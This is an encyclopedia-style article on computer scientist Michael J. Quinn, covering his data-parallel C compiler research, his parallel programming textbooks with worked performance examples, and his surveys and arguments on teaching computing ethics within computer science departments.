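# Michael J. Quinn's career: parallel computing, computing ethics and the deanship at Seattle University

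## Education, faculty posts and experiments with parallel compilers

Michael J. Quinn is an American computer scientist. For about twenty years he worked on parallel computing, the use of several processors at once to solve a problem faster, and specialized in compilers and algorithms. In the early 2000s he moved to computing ethics, the study of moral questions raised by computers and the work of building them, and he wrote a textbook on the subject for computing students. He was dean of the College of Science and Engineering at Seattle University from 2007 to 2022.

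### Education and posts

Quinn earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Gonzaga University and a master's in computer science from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. According to the publisher's biography for his *Ethics for the Information Age* (2020), he then worked for two years as a software engineer at Tektronix, an electronics company, before returning to graduate school. He earned a doctorate in computer science from Washington State University in 1983.

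Narsingh Deo supervised Quinn's thesis. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Michael Jay Quinn* page, it covered algorithms and data structures for graph problems on parallel machines with independent processors. A graph here is a set of points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads, and a typical graph problem is finding the shortest route between two towns. A year later, Quinn and Deo surveyed the field in *Parallel Graph Algorithms* (1984), a thirty-page article in *ACM Computing Surveys*.

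He taught at the University of New Hampshire and then, from 1989, at Oregon State University. According to the publisher's biography, he spent 24 years at the two universities combined. Since he moved to Seattle in 2007, he would have started at New Hampshire in 1983, probably straight after his doctorate.

Quinn became head of the computer science department at Oregon State University after serving as interim head. The university's announcement is undated, but it describes him as the author of three books and more than fifty professional papers. His third book came out in 1994 and his fourth in 2003, so the appointment most likely falls between those years. The department had 17 faculty members, 360 undergraduates and 60 graduate students at the time. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists six students who completed doctorates under him there between 1994 and 1998. He also taught an ethics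 course at Oregon State, but he became known for his research on compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into a form a machine can run.

### One problem, several kinds of machine

Adding two long lists of numbers shows what a parallel computer does. Suppose each list has 1,000 numbers and we want a third list that holds the sum of each pair. One processor performs the 1,000 additions in turn. Four processors can do 250 each, and because no sum depends on any other, they could in principle finish in a quarter of the time. The usual measure of success is speedup, the running time on one processor divided by the running time on several. If four processors cut a job from 60 seconds to 20, the speedup is 3 rather than 4 because some time goes on dividing the work, moving data and waiting.

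The parallel machines of the 1980s differed in how their processors ran instructions and used memory. On a SIMD computer ("single instruction, multiple data"), every processor carries out the same instruction at the same moment on its own data. Thinking Machines Corporation's Connection Machine worked this way. On a MIMD computer ("multiple instruction, multiple data"), each processor runs its own instructions at its own pace. MIMD computers include multicomputers, whose processors have separate memories and exchange messages, and multiprocessors, whose processors share one memory.

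Programmers had to handle these differences themselves. On the SIMD machine, a single statement could add the two lists. On a multicomputer, the programmer had to divide each list among the processors, write a loop for each part, and write instructions to send and receive any number that one processor needed from another. A multiprocessor needed no messages, because every processor could access all the data, but the programmer had to make sure that no processor used a result before another had finished computing it. The same job could therefore take three different programs, and a scientist had to rewrite a large program whenever the laboratory bought a different kind of computer.

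Many multicomputers of the period were hypercubes, named for the way their processors were connected. In a machine with eight processors, each sits at the corner of a cube and has a link along every edge that meets there. Bigger machines extend the pattern into more dimensions. *Coherent Parallel C*, which describes a language that Ed Felten and Steve Otto developed for such machines, explains what ordinary hypercube programming involved for a problem on a grid. Each processor held a patch of the grid, and the programmer managed the buffers and channels that carried edge values between patches.

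Quinn and Philip Hatcher, a computer scientist at New Hampshire, wanted to let people write a program for the simplest of these machines and run it on all of them. They started with C\*, an extension of the C programming language that Thinking Machines had developed for the Connection Machine. C\* is a data-parallel language, in which the programmer writes one operation and applies it to many data items together. In *Compiling C\* Programs for a Hypercube Multicomputer*, Quinn, Hatcher and Jourdennais (1988) addressed the problem of running such programs on a machine that does not work in lockstep.

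The National Science Foundation paid for the work. One grant, which ran from August 1989 to January 1994, gave the University of New Hampshire $342,915, according to Grantome, a database of research funding. According to the grant summary, if C* compilers could produce efficient code for the Connection Machine, for multicomputers and for multiprocessors, programmers could carry many algorithms from one kind of machine to another without rewriting them. Getting a lockstep program to run correctly on independent processors is not especially hard if every processor stops and waits after every instruction, but the program would then be very slow.

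### From lockstep to independent processors

Most of the published experiments use Dataparallel C, a variant of the original C*. The programmer imagines one virtual processor for each data item, so the two lists of 1,000 numbers call for 1,000 virtual processors. Bigot (1996) gives a similar explanation in *pC\**, a University of Arizona dissertation on a later C* system: each virtual processor owns one element of every list and performs the operation on those elements, conceptually at the same time as all the others.

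A real machine might have four processors. The compiler therefore gives the first of them elements 0 to 249, the second elements 250 to 499, and so on, and replaces the 250 imaginary processors in each group with an ordinary loop. For the addition, each real processor runs something like this:

```
for (i = 0; i < 250; i++)
    c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
```

That is plain C. All four processors run the same program on different data, an arrangement called SPMD, for "single program, multiple data". Nothing keeps them in step. The first processor may finish its loop well before the third starts, but the answer is the same as on a lockstep machine because no virtual processor reads another's data. Much of the efficiency comes from finding such stretches of code and not adding synchronization to them.

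Compilation becomes harder when virtual processors need each other's values. For example, a program might replace every number in a list with the average of its two neighbours. Element 250 belongs to the second processor, but its left neighbour, element 249, is in the first processor's memory. On a multicomputer, the compiler has to insert a message before the loop so that each processor receives the edge values it lacks. On a multiprocessor, the second processor can read element 249 directly, but the compiler has to insert a synchronization point, where every processor waits for the rest. Otherwise, the first processor might overwrite element 249 before the second has read it.

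The same hazard exists inside a single processor's loop. In lockstep, all the virtual processors read their neighbours' old values before any of them stores a new one. A loop works through the elements in order, so it has already changed element 10 by the time it reaches element 11. The translated program must therefore keep a copy of the old values and read from that.

Conditional statements are harder to compile. A programmer may write that only the virtual processors with a negative number should fetch a value from their neighbour. On a SIMD machine, the others sit idle. On a multicomputer, a real processor whose 250 numbers are all positive might skip that code and never send the value that the processor next to it is waiting for. The compiler has to arrange the program so that every real processor reaches the exchange, whether or not its own elements take part in the calculation.

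The overhead depends on the pattern of communication. Bigot distinguishes grid communication, where each element takes a value from a fixed distance away, from general communication, where the program computes the source of each value as it runs and there may be no obvious structure. Averaging neighbours is grid communication, and a compiler can determine the necessary messages from the program text. With general communication it often cannot, so run-time routines handle most of the work.

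Quinn and Hatcher's compiler produced C instead of machine code because every manufacturer already supplied a C compiler that could handle the last stage of translation. According to the summary of an earlier National Science Foundation grant, also in Grantome, moving the compiler to another hypercube or to a shared-memory multiprocessor was expected to require rewriting only the routing library, the routines that move data between processors.

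### The measurements

Some of the early results came from programs that the researchers had translated by hand. In *Data-parallel programming on multicomputers*, Quinn and Hatcher (1990) ran three of these on an nCUBE 3200, a hypercube. Two were favourable cases, one computing the Mandelbrot set, a fractal in which each point is calculated independently, and the other multiplying matrices. For programs like these, with a lot of parallelism and simple control, they judged that the compiler could match handwritten C. The third program used Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations. It is a better test because the processors must keep comparing and sharing data. At each step, the program searches a column for its largest entry, then uses that entry's row to update the remaining rows.

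By 1991, Lapadula, Quinn and colleagues had completed what they counted as the third generation of the multicomputer compiler, for Intel and nCUBE machines. In *Dataparallel C* (1991), they timed six benchmark programs on the nCUBE 3200 and reported "reasonable speedup". A journal article that July by Hatcher, Quinn and colleagues, *Data-parallel programming on MIMD computers* (1991), extended the comparison to three machines: the nCUBE 3200 and Intel iPSC/2, both hypercubes, and the Sequent Symmetry, a multiprocessor. This required two compilers, one for the hypercubes and one for the Sequent.

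*Architecture-independent scientific programming in data parallel C* (Hatcher, Quinn and colleagues, November 1991) covered three scientific programs, larger than typical benchmarks, on the same three machines: a model of ocean circulation, the "shallow-water" model of the atmosphere, and Sharks World, a simulation of sharks and fish. The group reported "good speedup" and said the programs were still portable.

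The researchers themselves described their compilers as "reasonable" and "good", and a speedup depends on the baseline used to calculate it. If a data-parallel program takes four times as long on one processor as an equivalent plain C program, and runs ten times faster on sixteen processors than on one, its speedup is 10 relative to itself but only 2.5 relative to plain C. Such a gap is realistic, since Bigot's later system generally performed within a factor of four of optimized sequential programs, a result he considered respectable. Hatcher and Quinn used the stricter comparison in their book of the same year, also called *Data-parallel programming on MIMD computers* (Hatcher and Quinn, 1991). For every benchmark, they printed the source code, the absolute running time on both a multiprocessor and a multicomputer, and the speedup relative to a sequential program, so that readers could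 judge whether the idea was feasible.

The case for portability is fairly strong. Programs in one language ran on machines from three manufacturers, two with separate memories and one with shared memory, and the programmer didn't have to write message-passing code. The ocean and atmosphere models were real scientific work. But the earlier hope about the routing library seems to have been only partly met. One compiler covered both hypercubes, while the Sequent needed its own, which the book describes in a separate chapter. The two compilers may well have shared a good deal of code. The book also has a chapter on writing efficient programs and often gives several solutions to the same problem to show the compilers' strengths and weaknesses. This suggests that programmers who wanted fast code still had to think about how the compiler would treat it.

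The people who designed the language and built the compilers also chose and tuned the test programs, so the timings are weak evidence of how an ordinary scientist would have fared. They also do not measure the effort of converting an existing program, the task most laboratories faced. *Translating an Existing Scientific Application from C to Dataparallel C*, a separate technical report, recorded that effort and compared running times before and after, but for only one sequential program. Bigot raised a different difficulty from his work on satellite images. When a program decides as it runs which part of an image to examine, the compiler cannot know the size of the data in advance, so methods that rely on analysing the program beforehand become much less effective.

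### Credit and later history

Quinn and Hatcher contributed a set of data-parallel C compilers that worked on several commercial machines, with accompanying measurements. The publisher's biography calls Quinn's work on parallel computing pioneering, but the idea of a data-parallel C came from Thinking Machines, and Felten and Otto were developing a similar language for MIMD machines at about the same time.

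Dataparallel C was a joint project of the University of New Hampshire and Oregon State University. Reference works credit it to New Hampshire alone, understandably, since Hatcher was there and the university held the 1989 grant. But Quinn had been at Oregon State since 1989, before most of the results appeared, and Oregon State issued some of the project's technical reports. These included Hatcher, Lapadula and colleagues (1990), *A Production-Quality C\* Compiler for a Hypercube Multicomputer*, and a paper on the shared-memory version, *Implementing a data parallel language on a tightly coupled multiprocessor*.

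At Oregon State, Dataparallel C also moved from specialized hardware to ordinary UNIX workstations. *Data-parallel programming on a network of heterogeneous workstations* (Nedeljkovic and Quinn, 1992) described a compiler and supporting software that ran Dataparallel C programs on a group of these machines with differing speeds. Other people might be using the workstations too, so a machine could slow down partway through a run. The system shifted work between machines during the run to compensate, and experiments showed that this helped.

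The approach influenced later languages more than it survived as a product. According to the University of New Hampshire's page *Data Parallel C Extensions* (1995), the American National Standards Institute approved a technical report on data-parallel extensions to C that drew mainly on C*. Bigot traced many of the data-parallel features of Fortran 90 and High Performance Fortran to experience with C*. Hatcher's C* compiler was still available and ran on most workstations when Crawford (2002) recommended it in a newsgroup post. Quinn's publication list in dblp's *BibTeX records* shows that he was working on a parallel compiler for the mathematical language MATLAB by 1998. Meanwhile, message passing, which Dataparallel C had hidden from programmers, became the usual way to program multicomputers, and Quinn later wrote a textbook that taught it.

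## Textbooks on parallel computing

Quinn wrote three textbooks on parallel computing for McGraw-Hill. The first, *Designing Efficient Algorithms for Parallel Computers* (1987), concentrated on algorithms, and he revised it as *Parallel Computing: Theory and Practice* (1994). In the third, *Parallel Programming in C with MPI and OpenMP* (2003), students write complete programs and time them. Library catalogs date it to either 2003 or 2004 because it went on sale in 2003 with a 2004 copyright.

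### From algorithms to working programs

Two-thirds of the material in the 1994 revision, *Parallel Computing*, was new, according to its Book News annotation. Quinn dropped chapters on logic programming and pipelined vector processors. He added chapters on programming languages, on assigning work to processors, and on algorithms for the PRAM, or parallel random-access machine. The PRAM is a theoretical computer whose processors can all reach a shared memory without delay. It is useful for working out how much parallelism a problem contains.

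The book also included graphs of the speedups that its algorithms achieved on real machines. Choosing a language to teach was difficult. Quinn covered Fortran 90, C*, Linda and Occam, but none of them was certain to be useful to a student who later worked on a different computer. The first standard for MPI, the Message Passing Interface, appeared in 1994, slightly too late for the book. Jason Moore, at Oregon State, had mentioned in a newsgroup thread, *Need introductory parallel programming book* (November 1993), that the new edition had been out for a few weeks.

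MPI is a library of functions that a C or Fortran program uses to exchange messages between processes, which are running copies of the program with separate memories. OpenMP followed in 1997 for machines with shared memory. It consists mainly of directives, lines that tell the compiler which parts of a program to run in parallel. In 1994, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker at NASA built a parallel computer called Beowulf from 16 ordinary processors and standard network equipment, and university departments could soon afford clusters of this kind.

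The publisher's promotional description of *Parallel Programming in C with MPI and OpenMP* says that practical parallel programming had "arrived" because of the MPI and OpenMP standards and cheap clusters. The book's contents support this claim. Both the 1994 and 2003 books have chapters on matrix multiplication, sorting, the fast Fourier transform and combinatorial search, but the 2003 book drops the PRAM chapter and replaces the survey of languages with a five-chapter introduction to 27 MPI functions. Students could now run the printed programs on equipment they were likely to have, though they had to write the message-passing code themselves.

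### Foster's design method

Quinn took his method for designing programs from Ian Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory. *Methodical Design* (Foster, 1995) divides the work into partitioning, communication, agglomeration and mapping.

In partitioning, the programmer breaks the calculation and its data into the smallest sensible tasks, ignoring how many processors the machine has. In the communication step, the programmer works out what values the tasks need from each other. Agglomeration then combines small tasks into larger ones, since tasks on the same processor don't need to exchange messages. In mapping, the programmer assigns the tasks to processors, trying to keep every processor busy without too much traffic between them. Foster put the machine-specific decisions last so that programmers would not settle too early on the design that the existing sequential program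 suggested.

Quinn attached checklists to each step. *Parallel Algorithm Design*, a version of his slides that Wonyong Sung adapted for Seoul National University, recommends at least ten times as many small tasks as processors. It also advises repeating a calculation on several processors if this takes less time than sending the result.

### The sieve of Eratosthenes

After the opening chapters, most of the book covers one problem at a time. The first is the sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient method for finding prime numbers. The program lists the whole numbers from 2 to n, marks the multiples of 2, then does the same for the next unmarked number, 3, and so on. For each prime k, marking can start at k², because smaller multiples are already marked. The program stops when k² is greater than n, and the unmarked numbers are the primes.

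Partitioning gives one task per number. The tasks must then communicate to find the smallest number still unmarked, which becomes the current prime. Because each number has its own task, this requires comparing results across the whole machine and then sending the prime to every task.

Agglomeration, or grouping the numbers, removes half of this communication. In his slides for *Parallel Programming in C with MPI and OpenMP*, Quinn compares two ways to do it. Assigning numbers to processes in turn makes it easy to tell which process holds a number, but it divides the work unevenly. With two processes, one would hold all the even numbers and do all the marking for 2. Quinn therefore gives each process a block of consecutive numbers.

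For n = 100 and four processes, Quinn's formula produces the blocks 2–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100. The program only needs the primes up to the square root of 100, which are 2, 3, 5 and 7. These are all in the first block, so process 0 can find each next prime without communicating with the others. When it broadcasts 7, the second process marks 49, the third marks 56, 63 and 70, and the fourth marks 77, 84, 91 and 98. Each process finds the first multiple in its block and then moves ahead seven places at a time instead of testing every number. This method works as long as the first block reaches the square root of n, and his program stops with an error message if there are too many processes for that.

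Mapping is then simple, with one process per processor. MPI supplies the two operations that involve every process. `MPI_Bcast` sends each new prime from process 0 to the rest, and at the end `MPI_Reduce` adds up the number of primes each process has found.

Quinn predicted the running time before measuring it. He found that marking one number took 85.47 nanoseconds and one message step took 250 microseconds. His one-processor time of 24.9 seconds corresponds to a list of 100 million numbers. On eight processors, the marking should take an eighth of that, or 3.11 seconds. He estimated that about 1,086 primes must be broadcast. Each broadcast takes three steps, because the number of processes that have the value doubles at every step. The broadcasts add 0.81 seconds, which brings the predicted total to 3.93 seconds. The measured time was 4.22 seconds, about 7% longer.

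He then improved the program three times. The times below are in seconds, and each column includes the changes in the columns before it.

| Processors | First version | Even numbers removed | Broadcasts removed | Loops reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.900 | 12.237 | 12.466 | 2.543 |
| 2 | 13.011 | 6.609 | 6.378 | 1.330 |
| 4 | 7.055 | 4.072 | 3.201 | 0.679 |
| 8 | 4.222 | 2.856 | 1.585 | 0.342 |
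| Speedup on 8 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

Removing the even numbers made the program faster but lowered its speedup, because it halved the marking but not the time spent on broadcasts. In the next version, every process computed the primes up to the square root of n itself, following the checklist's advice about repeating calculations. This raised the one-processor time by about 2% but cut the eight-processor time by almost half. The last change, which was unrelated to parallelism, had each process handle a small section of its block for all the primes before moving to the next section, so that the data stayed in the processor's cache, its small, fast memory. This made the program about five times faster on one processor. Over all the versions, better single-processor code made the program ten times faster, and adding the other seven processors contributed a further factor of seven.

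*An MPI implementation of the Sieve of Eratosthenes*, teaching code from the University of Edinburgh, divides the sieve among a chain of processes instead of into blocks. The first number each process receives from its predecessor is always prime.

### What OpenMP adds

An MPI programmer needs a parallel design from the start. With OpenMP, as Quinn and Sung explain, the programmer can begin with a working sequential program and make it parallel a piece at a time. For the sieve, a single directive is enough to divide the marking loop among several threads, which are streams of instructions that share one memory:

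```
#pragma omp parallel for
for (i = first; i < size; i += prime)
    marked[i] = 1;
```

With OpenMP, the program doesn't need to calculate blocks or broadcast primes, because every thread can read the same variables. But OpenMP alone works only within one shared memory, and each computer in a cluster has its own. The book's last chapter therefore combines OpenMP with MPI, using MPI between the computers and OpenMP among the processors inside each one.

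The University of Oslo's lecture notes on that chapter, *Mixed MPI-OpenMP programming*, include a calculation of the possible gain. In the example, a cluster has eight computers with two processors each, and 5% of a program is serial, 90% divides perfectly and 5% is hard to divide between MPI processes. With 16 MPI processes, each process repeats the hard-to-divide 5%, and the speedup is 6.4. With eight MPI processes of two threads each, the threads can share that 5%, and the speedup rises to 7.6. The example assumes that threads add no overhead, though the same notes list the time spent creating them as a drawback. The notes also give a rule of thumb that mixing MPI and OpenMP is hopeless unless OpenMP scales better than MPI within a single computer.

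### The performance formulas

In the chapter on performance, Quinn starts from one general expression for speedup and derives the better-known formulas from it. Its parts are the time for work that only one processor can do, the time for work that divides among p processors, and the overhead of running in parallel, such as sending messages. In the best case, the speedup is:

```
(serial + parallel) / (serial + parallel/p + overhead)
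```

Ignoring the overhead gives Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument at IBM in 1967. If f is the serial fraction of the running time on one processor, then:

```
speedup ≤ 1 / (f + (1 - f)/p)
```

In his slides for the chapter, *Parallel Programming with MPI and OpenMP*, Quinn applies Amdahl's law to a program that spends 95% of its time in a loop that can run in parallel. Eight processors can achieve a speedup of at most 5.9. With any number of processors, the speedup cannot exceed 1/f, where f is the fraction of time spent on code that must run sequentially. For this program, f is 5% and the limit is 20.

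John Gustafson and Edwin Barsis, at Sandia National Laboratories, objected in 1988 that people with a bigger computer usually solve a bigger problem. Nobody runs the same problem on more and more processors, Gustafson wrote, "except when doing academic research". Weiss, in *Performance Analysis*, his Hunter College notes to accompany Quinn's book, gives the example of a heat simulation, where more processors allow a finer grid. The Gustafson-Barsis law starts from the parallel run. If s is the share of that run's time that goes on serial work, then:

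```
scaled speedup = p + (1 - p)s
```

Quinn illustrates the Gustafson-Barsis law with ten processors and a serial share of 3%, which gives a scaled speedup of 9.73. He writes the law as an upper limit because it leaves out overhead. Weiss derives it as an equality but then agrees that an upper limit is more reasonable.

The fractions f and s are easy to confuse because both are called "the serial fraction", but f is a fraction of the running time on one processor and s is a fraction of the running time on several. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on one processor, 10 of them serial, so f is 0.1. On eight processors with no overhead, the serial part still takes 10 seconds and the other 90 shrink to 11.25. The run lasts 21.25 seconds, and s is 10/21.25, or 0.47. Amdahl's law with f = 0.1 gives a speedup of 4.71, and so does the Gustafson-Barsis law with s = 0.47. Putting 0.1 into the second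 formula gives 7.3, which is correct for a much larger job, one that would take 730 seconds on a single processor if the parallel run lasted 100. The two laws are consistent, but Amdahl's keeps the size of the problem fixed as processors are added, while the Gustafson-Barsis law keeps the running time fixed.

Neither law explains why a particular program is slow. For that, Quinn turns to a measure that Alan Karp and Horace Flatt published in 1990, the experimentally determined serial fraction:

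```
e = (1/speedup - 1/p) / (1 - 1/p)
```

This is Amdahl's law solved for f, with a measured speedup in place of the theoretical one. As processors are added, e stays the same if serial code is the only obstacle and rises if overhead is growing.

Suppose a program has f = 0.1. Amdahl's law allows a speedup of 3.08 on four processors and 4.71 on eight. If the measured speedups are 3.08 and 4.0, then e is 0.10 on four processors and (0.25 - 0.125)/0.875, or 0.14, on eight. The serial code has not changed, so something else is taking up time on the larger machine. The cause may be message passing, but Weiss points out that uneven work also raises e. For example, twelve equal tasks can be divided evenly among four processors but not among eight.

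Quinn makes the same point with two programs that both reach a speedup of 4.7 on eight processors. Serial code limits the first, where e is 0.1 throughout, while overhead limits the second, where e rises from 0.070 to 0.100. His figures also show that e is sensitive to rounding when there are few processors. He rounds the second program's speedup on two processors to 1.9, and calculating e from that number gives 0.053 instead of 0.070.

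For the first version of the sieve, e is 0.045 on two processors and 0.051 on eight, with some fluctuation in between. Quinn's model attributes most of the lost time to broadcasts. Broadcast time grows slowly with the number of processors, so e stays nearly flat, which a reader might mistake for a sign of serial code.

The formulas in Quinn's slides and Weiss's notes agree, but Weiss warns that older printings of Quinn's book contain errors in the derivation of the Karp-Flatt measure, e. He follows Karp and Flatt's own derivation instead and reproduces their results for Linpack, a standard test that solves linear equations. On an Alliant FX/80, e rose from 0.031 with two processors to 0.048 with eight, while on a Cray Y-MP it stayed at about 0.021 from three processors upward.

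Quinn's last measure, isoefficiency, describes how fast a problem must grow to keep processors equally busy as more are added. Memory usually limits this growth. For a simulation on a grid, the memory needed per processor stays constant, so the program can scale up indefinitely. Floyd's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, needs memory per processor in proportion to p(log p)², where p is the number of processors. Going from 8 processors to 16 would require about three and a half times as much memory in each.

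### Who used the books, and what has dated

A publisher claims that "hundreds of universities" have used Quinn's parallel computing textbooks. This is plausible for three books over more than thirty years, but publicly available evidence confirms only a small part of it. Courses at Hunter College, the University of Oslo and Colorado State University used the 2003 book, and Seoul National University adapted the book's slides. Mount Holyoke College probably used it too, because its *Sieve of Eratosthenes with Message Passing* (2007) is a class plan for discussing "Chapter 5", and Quinn's fifth chapter is about the sieve. Many syllabuses from the 1990s and 2000s are no longer online, so the short list is only weak evidence against the claim. A shared Minnesota catalog lists *Parallel programming in C with MPI and openMP* at two universities, but a library can own a book that no course has assigned.

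Opinions of the books are even scarcer. David Bader, then at the University of Maryland, recommended the 1987 book in the 1993 newsgroup thread as one of three introductions to parallel algorithms. Weiss, who had taught from the 2003 book, called it a "very fine textbook" in *Motivation, Background, and Key Concepts*. Goodreads users have been less enthusiastic about *Parallel Programming in C with MPI and OpenMP*, rating it about 3.4 out of 5 on average, but only 18 have rated it.

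The latest clear sign of classroom use is from November 2019, when Rajopadhye (2019) taught Quinn's seventh chapter at Colorado State in *Performance Modeling & Analysis*. The department's version of the chapter's slides also clarifies one of his exercises. Each frame of an animated film takes 99 seconds to render and 1 second to save, and students must find the speedup on 100 processors. Quinn did not specify whether the processors could save frames at the same time. The speedup is 100 if they can and, by Amdahl's law, about 50 if they can't. The Colorado State version specifies that they can't.

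The 2003 book's OpenMP material is now incomplete because it predates OpenMP 3.0, released in May 2008 (NERSC, 2009). That version added tasks, which suit irregular work that does not fit into a simple loop. The book also predates the general use of graphics processors for scientific computing. Quinn does not appear to have revised it, while Peter Pacheco's competing textbook, *An Introduction to Parallel Programming*, has had a second edition.

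The combination of MPI and OpenMP has outlasted the machines of 2003. Blaas-Schenner, Haas and Hager (2026) were still teaching it in February 2026 at the supercomputing center in Stuttgart, in *Hybrid Programming in HPC*, along with MPI for accelerators such as graphics processors. Quinn's final chapter is more relevant now than when he wrote it, because multicore chips put several processors with a shared memory inside every computer in a cluster. Foster's four steps are also still in use, for instance in the open textbook chapter *Parallel Programming Design Methods*. The performance formulas do not depend on particular hardware, although a student repeating the sieve experiment today would need to measure the marking and message times again.

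## From teaching a course to writing on computing ethics

Oregon State had offered a course on computers, ethics and society for more than a decade when Quinn (2006) described it in *On Teaching Computer Ethics within a Computer Science Department*. Quinn had taught it nine times by then. The course, Social and Ethical Issues in Computer Science, was for third-year students and was still running in 2021, according to Oregon State University's *CS 391* syllabus (2021).

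The first edition of Quinn's textbook, *Ethics for the Information Age*, has a 2005 copyright date. His papers on teaching the subject, including the one on the Oregon State course, came out the following year. He presented a method called case-based analysis in March, and *Introducing ethical issues into the curriculum* (Appel, Miller and Quinn, 2006), a one-page conference item, followed in October.

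The dates suggest that the course led to the book, and this inference is reasonable because the book follows the same plan as the essays Quinn set his students: learn some ethical theories, then use them to examine a problem in computing. The publisher's biography says only that his focus shifted to computer ethics in the early 2000s. He gave no reason for the shift in his paper on the course or in a long interview about technology and ethics, EDUCAUSE's *Examining Digital Ethics at Seattle University* (2021).

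### The 2005 survey

ABET, which accredits US degree programs in engineering and computing, had accredited about 200 undergraduate computer science programs at the time. Its Standard IV-17 required "sufficient coverage of social and ethical implications of computing" but did not prescribe a course. In April and May 2005, Quinn asked 50 of the departments how they met the standard. He reported that 55% required an ethics course taught within the department and 15% required one taught elsewhere, usually in philosophy. The other 30% covered ethics in technical courses, most often software engineering, the final-year project or introductory programming.

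Quinn printed each department's answer in a table, so readers can check the totals. Twenty-seven departments taught their own course, seven relied on another department and 15 included ethics in other courses. At the University of Alabama in Huntsville, computer science and philosophy took turns teaching the course. Quinn's percentages are correct only if Huntsville counts as half a department in each of the first two groups, which makes little difference to the result. He wrote that most in-house courses were worth three semester credits, but the majority was slim, at 14 of the 27, and eight were worth less than two.

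Sampling error matters more. A random sample of 50 from about 200 has a margin of roughly 12 percentage points either way, so the true share of accredited programs with an in-house course could have been from 43% to 67%. "More than half" is correct for the departments Quinn polled, but it may not hold for all accredited programs.

He also saw an apparent trend toward in-house courses, although a single poll cannot show a trend. He based this on phone conversations in which several department heads told him they had created a course after trouble at an accreditation visit. He did not say how many had told him this, or whether any departments had moved away from in-house courses.

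Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'*, called the sample unrepresentative because it was mostly smaller public universities and left out most flagship state universities and large private ones. That is a good reason not to apply the 55% to all US universities, but it matters less for Quinn's question, since he set out to describe only accredited programs.

Weichert and colleagues checked the degree requirements of 250 programs around the world and found that 33% required a separate computing ethics course. Among the US programs, 40% required one (45% at public universities and 26% at private ones). In *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) took a random sample of all four-year US programs, including small colleges that earlier surveys had missed, and also counted ethics teaching within other courses.

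| Survey | Programs | What counted | Share requiring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn, 2005 | 50 accredited US programs | An ethics course in any department | 70% |
| Weichert and colleagues, 2025 | 145 US programs, mainly at research universities | A separate computing ethics course | 40% |
| Barkhuff and Zegura, 2026 | 100 US programs | Any ethics teaching | 55% |

Barkhuff and Zegura's 55% matches Quinn's main figure by coincidence. On their broader measure, every department in Quinn's poll would have qualified. They found that accreditation was a major reason for ethics requirements, which probably explains much of the gap. The surveys' samples and definitions differ too much to show whether requirements have become more or less common since 2005. Newer degrees in artificial intelligence are no more uniform. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) found that more than a third of 66 AI majors,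 and just under a quarter of 87 AI minors, required a course on AI ethics.

### Who should teach it

Quinn argued that computer science professors should teach their students ethics, even though they usually leave calculus to mathematicians. They use mathematics in their own classes, but many are reluctant to raise moral questions there, so a student who takes ethics only in a philosophy department may never see a computer scientist "doing ethics". Professors who teach the course themselves act as role models, showing that anyone can and should think about the ethics of everyday decisions.

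An in-house course can also spend more time on situations that computing professionals face. Its teachers, once used to discussing ethics, can bring it into their other courses. Quinn thought this might be the most important benefit, but he had no measurements to support it. His survey couldn't test it either, because he asked only departments without their own ethics course where else the subject came up.

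Some colleagues objected that computer scientists should not be teaching values. Quinn replied, following the philosopher James Moor, that they do so whenever they explain why a clear, well-documented program is better than a tangled one. For professors who might accept this but still be nervous about moral values, Quinn cited Edsger Dijkstra's 1968 letter attacking the "go to" statement, an instruction that makes a program jump to another line. Dijkstra claimed that programmers who used more of these statements tended to be worse programmers. When no proof or controlled study can settle such a dispute, people have to rely on logic, the evidence they have and shared values, as they do in moral philosophy.

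The comparison shows that computer scientists already argue about values, but it doesn't show that they argue well. Quinn called their quarrels over programming languages "religious debates".

He considered lack of expertise a more substantial obstacle. He wrote that professors could prepare by reading, asking philosophers to explain confusing points and asking liberal arts colleagues for advice on leading discussions. But they would be far more willing to do this if departments counted work on ethics toward salary, promotion and tenure.

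Quinn acknowledged that at least some departments had a separate ethics course mainly for a more practical reason. ABET's evaluators wanted to see graded student work on ethics. When ethics is spread over several courses, instructors may not assign any such work, and the department may struggle to collect what there is. A general philosophy course produces graded work but may have little to do with computing. A separate course taught within the department solves both problems.

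ABET now requires graduates to be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice" that take legal and ethical principles into account. There is still no compulsory ethics course, and Weichert and colleagues question whether there should be one.

The same paper summarizes an argument that directly opposes Quinn's. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues wrote in 2021 that ethics courses isolated in separate departments encourage computer scientists to claim a social expertise they lack. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, philosophers and computer scientists design short ethics modules for technical courses, and philosophers do much of the teaching. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) traces the program partly to a growing recognition that separate ethics courses did not reliably affect how students did technical work.

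Dougherty's own proposed module could take just fifteen minutes. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer every question of a certain kind about what programs do. After proving it, an instructor could ask which commercial products are advertised as doing things the theorem rules out. Quinn hoped that ethics would spread from a separate course into the technical ones, whereas embedding puts it there from the start. According to IT Brew's *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024), Amruth Kumar, co-chair of the committee behind the 2023 curriculum guidelines, wants ethics embedded in every class, with privacy and security coming up in a database course, for example.

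*What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) supports the idea that embedding presents ethics as integral to computing, but warns that engineering instructors would need training in philosophy. Quinn had already met this obstacle, and embedding extends it across the curriculum. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) raises the criticism that teaching ethics one context at a time leaves students without a general framework for new situations.

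One compromise is for departments to share the teaching. In *Five Years Teaching Ethics and Computing*, Partridge, Gorin and colleagues (2024) described a separate course that philosophy and computer science departments ran together, and credited part of its success to philosophical material beyond moral theory. In *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education*, Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) surveyed 318 US computing educators. About 67% wanted a team from several disciplines to teach ethics, 21.5% wanted only computing faculty, and 4% preferred faculty from outside computing. 57% favored combining a separate course with ethics teaching inside technical courses.

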